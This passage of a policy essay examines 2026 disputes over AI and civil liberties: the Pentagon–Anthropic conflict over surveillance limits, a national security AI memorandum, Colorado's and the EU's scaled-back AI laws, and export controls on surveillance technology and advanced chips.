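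Agencies have made use of that uncertainty. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, argue in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. They cite a 2021 memo from the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, and a New York Times report that intelligence analysts had used Americans' phone location data without warrants. The Pentagon's intelligence manual treats information the public can buy as "publicly available".

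Until recently, agencies could collect far more of this data than their staff could read. Suppose an agency buys the location histories of 100 million people, and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out from one history where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. Doing this for everyone would take one full-time analyst more than 8,000 years. If a language model could do it for one cent per person, it would cost $1 million. The model could also combine the results with social media posts to identify everyone who had attended a certain protest. The purchase would be as lawful as before, but the agency could now learn something about everyone in the data.

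Civilian agencies already use AI in related ways. ACLU and CDT cite press reports that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students who appeared "pro-Hamas" and revoke their visas, and that the Border Patrol monitors drivers and detains some whose travel patterns look suspicious. Lin's account of the dispute does not show that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or had a specific plan to do so. Amodei was asking for protection against surveillance that was legal and that AI had made easy.

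International human rights law requires any interference with privacy to be necessary and proportionate as well as lawful. Profiling 100 million people who are under no suspicion would almost certainly fail that test. But "any lawful use" refers to American law, so a Pentagon lawyer could approve such a programme and comply with the clause without considering proportionality.

### Who should set the limits

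The government's best argument is that limits on military force should come from people voters can remove from office. A missile manufacturer doesn't choose targets, and a company that could withhold AI in the middle of an operation would have power over war without any responsibility for the outcome. Anthropic's limits appeal to people who worry about surveillance, but another supplier might use the same power to refuse to help defend an ally its owner disliked. An officer under attack could hardly rely on the Pentagon calling Anthropic for an exception in real time, as Michael said the company's leaders had proposed in December.

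Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He presented the limits partly as facts about the product, as an aircraft manufacturer might state the speed above which a wing could fail. That reasoning suits autonomous weapons, since a supplier may know better than its customer how often the model makes mistakes. It is less convincing for surveillance, because a model can probably sort location data well enough to do serious harm, and Amodei's main objection was that the government ought not to conduct such surveillance. That is a political judgement, which the government says a vendor has no mandate to make.

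But elections control surveillance less well than most other policies. Voters can't judge a secret programme, and officials can use surveillance against the journalists and opponents who might remove them from office. Congress is elected too, and it has neither authorised AI profiling of the whole population nor closed the legal gap for purchased data. The officials who demanded the clause were claiming for the executive alone all the discretion that Congress had left open.

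The argument about democratic control also doesn't justify everything the government did. It justifies buying from someone else, which Anthropic accepted and Lin expressly allowed, but not stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business.

### The June memorandum on national security AI

On 5 June 2026, after the D.C. Circuit had heard the case but before either court had issued a final ruling, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with national security roles, and replaces President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

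Trump tells agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers. He writes that competitors have been deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while earlier administrations slowed America down.

The rules for suppliers respond to the fears in Michael's memorandum. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must buy from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to become contract requirements (*National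 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The rules do not include the phrase "any lawful use". A written prohibition that the supplier cannot enforce might not count as a "capability to prevent use", but a model trained to refuse certain tasks probably would.

The memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" or to censor free speech. Their use of AI must respect the Constitution and American privacy law, and agency heads are responsible for compliance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the civil liberties language "lip service". The criticism is fair on purchased data, because agencies may still carry out surveillance that is authorised and lawful, however many people it covers. The memorandum also creates no rights that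 anyone can enforce in court.

The guidance it replaced was more specific. In October 2024 the Biden administration barred national security agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech and assembly. That rule applied even if the data had been bought legally. Trump repealed the guidance, as any later president could.

### Whether the race explains the dispute

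Hegseth justified the whole January strategy as a race against America's "adversaries". He didn't name any, but China is the other leading country in AI. That reason is believable for much of the strategy, because a military that expects its rivals to adopt new models quickly has good cause to shorten its own approvals. This is the first of the three ways competition can lead to lost rights, in which a government drops protections to gain speed.

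Competition with China explains the surveillance demand poorly. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans had not stopped the Pentagon from adopting Claude, and Hegseth was delighted with the result. By forcing the issue, the military lost a model it valued and needed a six-month programme to replace it. Hegseth justified the clause by saying that usage policies might limit lawful military applications, which is an argument about control over the supplier. If China offered to stop the mass surveillance of its own citizens, and inspectors could verify it, the Pentagon would still have no military reason to accept the same limit at home. A verified Chinese offer to give up autonomous weapons would be different, because those weapons could threaten American troops.

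This does not prove that the Pentagon wanted to watch Americans, because it may have objected to any limits set by a supplier. If so, the loss of the surveillance ban was a by-product of a dispute about authority, and it fits poorly as either harm from competition or harm by choice. An agreement with China would not have prevented it.

The record better supports the route in which officials invoke security against people who object. If Lin is right, the government did this to Anthropic directly. Even if the D.C. Circuit is right about motive, other companies can see the consequences of refusing. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. In the case before Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies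 argued that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI openly.

### Whether rival companies could have held a common line

Competition between American companies mattered more in this case than competition with China. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other suppliers, as OpenAI's agreement confirmed within hours. If every frontier company had insisted on the same surveillance ban, he would have had to accept it, use a weaker model or force a company to comply.

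Each company had a strong reason not to insist. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years, but it estimated that the full set of penalties could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026 alone. A company that might have given up one contract on principle could easily decide not to risk the rest of its business. Lin's ruling reduces that danger if it survives on appeal, but the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves companies at risk of exclusion from the whole military supply chain.

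Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, and several trade associations also backed it. This support required little of the rival companies, since none had to turn down the Pentagon's money. A common position would have required the companies to commit themselves before the ultimatum, while the Pentagon still needed all of them.

Even a united industry might not have held out for long. Hegseth had already raised the Defense Production Act, and NSPM-11 allows agencies to adapt open-source models or build their own. The Pentagon could run an open model on its own computers without a supplier's continued consent. That model would probably be less capable than the best commercial ones, but sorting location records doesn't require the most capable model.

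The ban was also a weak protection. It covered only Americans. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use, and would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak. The ban's main value was that an official who wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance would have had to break a written promise, which might have made subordinates hesitate or given a whistleblower a violation to report. A statute requiring a warrant for purchased data would have the same effect for every model and supplier, and courts could enforce it.

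## The race argument against AI laws in the United States and the European Union

Legislators can also weaken or delay a law that binds every supplier. Colorado and the European Union (EU) adopted broad AI laws in 2024. In 2026 Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect, and the EU postponed its law's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. The Trump administration attacked Colorado's law as an obstacle to winning the AI race, while European leaders said their companies had to become more competitive.

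### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's 2024 law covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), both the developer of a high-risk system and the company using it (the deployer) had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended harm to a protected group. The law presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps, such as assessing the system's impact and reviewing the system every year.

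Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care and focuses on telling people about decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the law, and *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains the full text.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, though older discrimination laws still apply |
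| Looking for it | Impact assessment and annual review | Not required |
| Reporting it | To the attorney general within 90 days | Not required |
| Informing people | Notice when AI is a substantial factor in a decision | Notice in advance, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
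| Start date | 1 February 2026, later moved to 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a landlord's screening software recommends 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of equally reliable Black applicants. Under the 2024 law, an annual review should have found the gap, and the landlord would have had to report it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that software was involved, can correct a wrong debt record and can ask for a person to review the decision. But the applicant sees only their own file, which may contain no error, and nobody has to compare the two groups. A lawyer who already suspected discrimination could still sue under older laws and ask for the landlord's records.

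The new law is stronger in some respects. It applies more broadly in finance and health care, and companies can't use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Human reviewers must also have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and may not simply defer to the software.

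The new law's list of covered decisions doesn't include policing. In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly considered three bills that would have restricted police access to data that could identify people, including past locations from licence-plate readers, but it postponed all three indefinitely.

### Why Colorado changed course

Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Critics objected to its broad scope, the burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty about how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The legislature had already postponed the start date once, in 2025, months before the White House acted against state AI laws.

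Federal pressure came late, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's AI law, mainly on free speech grounds. The US Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird reported that Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement until the state had finished its rules or amended the law. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The legislature then replaced the law before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

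The replacement passed the state Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, compared with 28–7 and 41–22 for the original. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators and weakened those who wanted to keep the duty of care, but it can't explain why the governor and much of the legislature had been trying to change the law for two years.

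### The executive order against state laws

President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It doesn't name China or any other adversary. Trump writes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he says may force models to produce false results.

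A president can't cancel a state law by order. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption, but only Congress can pass such a law or give an agency the power to make one. The order therefore relies on indirect tools:

- Lawsuits. A Justice Department task force has the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- Money. States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Agencies must also consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing such laws.
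- Agency action. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.
- Legislation. White House advisers must draft a national law that overrides conflicting state laws. It must leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and on the state's own use of AI, among other subjects.

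The FTC's task rests on an unusual theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. The theory holds that a state that makes a company alter a model's "truthful outputs" to avoid discrimination is making it deceive people, so federal law overrides the state's. This argument might work against a law that required a chatbot to misstate a fact, but it works poorly for a score predicting who will be a good tenant, because the score is an estimate and may repeat the bias of past decisions. Adjusting the score to remove that bias could make it more accurate.

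The FTC voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as overridden where it conflicts with federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority. States were still passing more AI laws six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

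### Preemption in Congress

Congress could settle the matter, but it has repeatedly failed to do so. Republicans tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed limiting state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committees but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

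Obernolte and Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI. Colorado's new requirement to notify rejected applicants would therefore probably survive, because it applies to the landlord or employer. Its requirement that developers give documents to companies that use their AI is more likely to be blocked, since a court might count this as risk disclosure.

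On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan described a different approach called floor preemption. The federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep more protective laws. For example, if the federal law required incidents to be reported within 15 days, a state could require a report within 7 days but could not allow 30. Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required fewer audits than the federal law but published them all, somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective.

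Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2026 and take control in January. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that members of the new Congress want tougher AI rules, but the president prefers light ones and could veto any bill. If Congress and the president deadlocked, state laws would stay in place unless courts struck them down. xAI's pending challenge could still delay the narrower law that replaced Colorado's AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

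### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act is broader than either Colorado law because it also covers police, migration authorities and courts. Its bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three of them prohibit practices close to those of Chinese police and local governments:

- Social scoring. Nobody may rate people on their behaviour over time and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. A city could not refuse someone housing because of unpaid library fines.
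- Predicting crime from a profile. Police may not predict that a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. They may use software to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime.
- Live face recognition in public places by police. There are exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Police need national legislation that permits it and approval from a court or independent authority, which can follow shortly afterwards in urgent cases.

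Other bans stop companies from indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and from inferring people's race, politics or religion from biometric data.

The ban on live recognition leaves a large gap, because police can film a demonstration and run the recording through face recognition later. The Act treats this as high-risk, so police must link each search to a criminal offence or investigation and get approval from a court or other authority. They do not need approval to make a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence.

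High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies and some companies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties resemble those in Colorado's 2024 law but are more detailed.

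The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. If an intelligence service scanned a crowd's faces to look for foreign agents, the Act would not restrict it, although national law and human rights treaties would. If police then used the same system to look for shoplifters, the Act would apply. The exemption exists because the EU's founding treaties already made national security each member state's responsibility and governments wanted to keep it that way. Rivalry over AI had little to do with it. The exemption still frees the agencies with the most secret surveillance from the Act's bans.

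### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Its stated aim was to simplify the AI Act while maintaining the level of protection, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties should start only after it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case these were late. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May that set fixed dates instead.

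| Rules | Original date | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged for the original bans |
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as hiring or police software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

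The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they also add new bans, give the Commission's AI Office more power to enforce the Act and make it easier to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The last change weakens privacy but could help against discrimination. For example, a bank can't easily check whether its software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group without knowing each applicant's ethnicity.

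The delay reduces protection. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, biometrics is one of the postponed fields, so for another sixteen months the Act itself will not require court approval for police to search recordings of a protest. National and data protection laws still apply, but they vary in strictness. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay gives companies longer to sell exempt systems. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

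### Whether fear of rivals caused the changes

Trump administration officials openly invoke the race. When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, describes the reasoning that if winning matters most, bias and privacy matter less, except where they affect who wins.

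But in the same announcement, Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon attacked Colorado's law as "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In a legal claim unrelated to China, the department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity.

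If China signed an enforceable agreement to impose Colorado's 2024 rules on its own companies, Shumate's argument about falling behind would be much weaker. Dhillon's argument would be unaffected, so the administration would probably still oppose the law. This suggests that the federal attack mostly reflects a choice about what counts as discrimination, with the race as an additional argument. Trump's willingness to let states keep child safety rules supports this interpretation, because those rules also cost companies money.

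China is also a poor example of a rival without rules. Its censorship rules already slow its companies down, and Werbach notes that China has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States.

In Europe there are at least four explanations besides rivalry with China and the United States:

- Missing standards. The AI Act sets general goals, such as accuracy, and leaves the detail to technical standards. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. The new dates are meant to ensure that standards and support are ready before enforcement, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.
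- Cost. Without standards, each company has to work out what compliance means and may pay for tests that a regulator later rejects.
- Lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.
- American trade pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

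The standards problem best explains the delay. It existed regardless of what other countries did, and the Commission's first proposal tied the start of the duties to the standards. An agreement with Washington and Beijing would not have made the standards ready any sooner. But the problem doesn't explain everything. The Commission published the AI amendments with a second package to loosen rules on data and cybersecurity, which suggests a wider drive to help business. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that Europe could still compete.

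Another weakness of the competitiveness argument is that American and Chinese companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU must meet the same duties as European ones, so the Act doesn't give them a direct advantage there. European companies may still suffer, because they depend more on their home market and have less money for lawyers.

Lobbying and competition are hard to separate because fear of a rival is one reason companies lobby. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in reporting a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. A developer that invests in safety pays for it alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so it has a reason to cut safety work and to press governments for weaker rules.

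The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps.

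"Competitive dynamics", meaning a race by developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 without new safeguards. It was level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They lowered that estimate to about 7 percent if pragmatic steps were taken, one of the largest drops for any risk. But competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

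These figures show that many specialists take the danger of racing seriously and think ordinary policy could reduce it. They are weak evidence of its size, since people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and the experts had no proven record as forecasters. The figures also provide little evidence about why Colorado or the EU changed its law. The definition of the risk already assumes that racing leads to unsafe releases, and the thresholds for catastrophe are far above the harm from a biased hiring system.

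### The case for lighter or uniform rules

Supporters of a single national law argue that fifty sets of state rules hurt the people they are meant to protect. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies. If one state's law costs $200,000 a year to follow, that is 10 percent of revenue for a start-up earning $2 million, but 0.0002 percent for a company earning $100 billion. Rules that drive out small competitors leave customers with fewer choices and make them more dependent on the largest companies. People are also harmed when a useful medical or educational product arrives late.

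Lighter rules can protect people better than stricter ones if companies follow them. A rejected applicant may benefit more from a clear notice and a second look by a person than from an impact assessment that nobody outside the company reads. A national law would also protect tenants in every state, including those without a law like Colorado's.

These are good reasons for a uniform law, but that law could be strict and still replace fifty sets of rules with one. The December 2025 order calls for a national standard that is "minimally burdensome", and only the requirement of minimal burden would remove protections. A federal minimum that states could exceed would help the tenant in the unprotected state, though companies would still face some differences between states. The technology trade association CCIA prefers one rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes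 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### How strict rules can spread

Trade can strengthen the protections that fear of rivals is supposed to weaken. The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. For a foreign company, using the European standard everywhere is often cheaper than making a separate European version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide, and countries such as Brazil passed similar laws.

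AI rules may spread to other countries less reliably than privacy law did. A company can train a hiring model once and still change its settings for each country. It can also decide not to release a product somewhere, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models in the EU. And the threat of losing market access won't influence a government that builds surveillance tools for its own police and doesn't want to export them.

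In *From a 'race to AI' to a 'race to AI regulation'* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argued that competition over AI also leads governments to compete in regulating it. Good rules can make people more willing to use AI and give companies legal certainty, which helps a country compete in AI. A government that regulates early may also shape the rules others adopt.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a government gained 1 point by dropping its safeguards. If strict rules brought it more than 1 point in trust, investment and influence, keeping them would be the better choice whatever its rival did, even without a treaty or inspections. The EU seemed to expect such a benefit in 2024, and Colorado's first law used the same category of high-risk systems and a similar division of duties. Two years later, Colorado had dropped that approach and the EU had postponed it. Neither has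 shown that the approach fails commercially, because neither tried the full set of duties first.

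## Export controls on chips and surveillance tools

The AI laws of Colorado and the EU protect people in those places. A government that wants to protect people from a foreign police force has fewer options, and the main one is to restrict what its own companies sell. Export controls forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. They don't need the repressive government's agreement, but they work best when most of the capable suppliers take part, so they usually involve some states cooperating against others.

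### The 2019 listings over Xinjiang

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that can receive American goods only under a special licence. Twenty belonged to the Xinjiang police. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and iFlyTek, which developed Shanghai's 206 System for prosecutors. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019) cites the 28 organisations' part in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

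The listing requires anyone sending these organisations an item covered by American export law to get a licence, even if the item ships from a third country. The department presumes that it will refuse a licence for most items, but it reviews medical products and a few other goods case by case. The United States acted alone, so a Japanese or German company could still sell the organisations equipment that American law did not cover.

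Early reports suggested that the companies had coped with the listing. A year later, Feng and Xue (2020) reported in *China’s AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge* that the firms had overcome what had looked like a threat to their survival. Biometric Update relayed a claim that Megvii's revenue had returned to its earlier level.

The best evidence is less favourable to the companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare Chinese firms before and after the United States listed them with firms it did not list. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, staff by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency, so most firms shrank without closing. These findings can be consistent with the early reports. If a firm's revenue would have grown from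 100 to 300 without listing, a 58 percent reduction leaves it at 126, which is above its old revenue but far below what it would have earned.

The estimate covers firms listed for any reason, and most of the 1,300-plus Chinese firms added since 2013 had nothing to do with Xinjiang. The data also can't show whether listed firms set up new companies to get around the controls. Studies disagree about whether listing pushes firms to do more research of their own. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending, while several studies reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found more research or more patents.

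None of these studies measures what happened to people in Xinjiang. A camera maker could lose 58 percent of its revenue in foreign markets and still supply the local police. The listings helped end Nvidia's and Intel's work for China's largest surveillance companies, but by then those companies could replace much of what they lost, so the benefit to Uyghurs was probably small.

Uyghur groups welcomed the decision, and one Uyghur-American whose mother had disappeared in Xinjiang called it "overdue", according to The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020). But Washington acted during a trade war, and many people in China saw an attempt to hold back the country's leading AI companies. Fortune (2019) also described slower Chinese AI development as a desirable effect for the Trump administration. Concern for human rights is hard to separate from economic rivalry when the companies that watch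 Uyghurs are also national AI champions. A better test of American sincerity is whether Washington also lists firms from friendly countries. In 2021 it listed Israel's NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, which was not a rival in AI.

### A code of conduct for exporters

In December 2021 Australia, Denmark, Norway and the United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to bring in other exporters. Its code of conduct followed in March 2023. Baker McKenzie (2023) lists 24 subscribing states, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Any state may join, but the list did not include Israel or China, which made about 15 percent of the surveillance AI deals in the trade data described earlier.

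The text, DFAT's *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology* (DFAT is Australia's foreign ministry), is voluntary. Subscribers commit to:

- "make efforts" to keep their laws able to control exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses, to buyers who might use them for serious abuses
- share information about risky technologies and hold regular meetings
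- seek assurances from buyers that they will not misuse or resell the goods
- encourage companies to check how their products could affect human rights.

The code does not list any forbidden products or buyers. For example, if Canada refuses a licence for a crowd-monitoring system because the customer jails protesters, France may still approve the same sale without breaking any commitment, although the two governments should at least have discussed the risk. A stricter code could have required France to consult Canada first and explain its decision.

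The code's clearest effect was in American law. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) explains that the United States made "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit ground for adding a company to the Entity List. The United States listed more companies at about the same time, some of them over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Mayer Brown (2023) took this as a sign that it meant to follow the code. However, it had already listed companies on human rights grounds in 2019, so it could have done all this without the other 23 states.

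### The Pall Mall Process on spyware

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools, including spyware such as Pegasus. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such tools. Freedom House has identified 48 governments that pursue dissidents abroad, and at least 19 of them use commercial spyware.

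The process has produced two voluntary documents. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which 27 countries have signed, covers governments as buyers and users as well as sellers. Under the code, licensing officials should consider the risk of internal repression and approve a sale only to a specific user for a defined, lawful purpose. Governments should also put their own hacking under independent review and give victims a way to seek redress. Many of these commitments carry qualifiers such as "where applicable and as appropriate".

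The guidelines for industry followed on 11 November 2026. Under them, companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties. Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). The campaign group Access Now had wanted suppliers to be required to include a switch that could disable the software, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

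Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian study that found little sign that any signatory to the code had changed how it handles these tools. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that there is no clear way to track what countries do. Alexandra Paulus, a German security researcher, says that drafting the code started debates inside governments that had never discussed the subject. But she doubts that states with weaker intelligence agencies will accept being held to account, since they consider the tools important to their security.

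Membership is a further problem. In July 2026 Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, were still outside the process, and so was Spain. Several participants, such as Poland, Hungary and Greece, have had spyware scandals of their own. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, argues that the process makes spyware look normal by describing how to use it responsibly. Her criticism has some force, because a government can sign the code, keep its spyware and present itself as a responsible user. But a treaty banning the tools outright would probably attract few of the governments that own them. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) calls on states to work towards binding rules.

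Governments could do more even without a treaty, because they are the spyware companies' customers. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year from governments that endorsed the guidelines and could earn another $10 million by selling to a government that hacks journalists. If the endorsers refused to buy from any company that made such a sale, the company would have a net loss of $40 million from making it. The 2025 code only asks states to explore ways of excluding irresponsible companies from public contracts. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) explains how states can use existing licensing rules in the meantime.

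### Controls on advanced chips

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls on AI chips to try to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier AI, for both military and civilian uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
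| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China, which Washington later tightened |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule plans a licensing system for the whole world |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, then allows them again |
| May 2025 | The administration says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
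| January 2026 | Washington opens a route for sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | New limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. A seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The United States also takes a 25 percent cut, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. None of these conditions addresses whether the buyer helps the state censor or monitor people.

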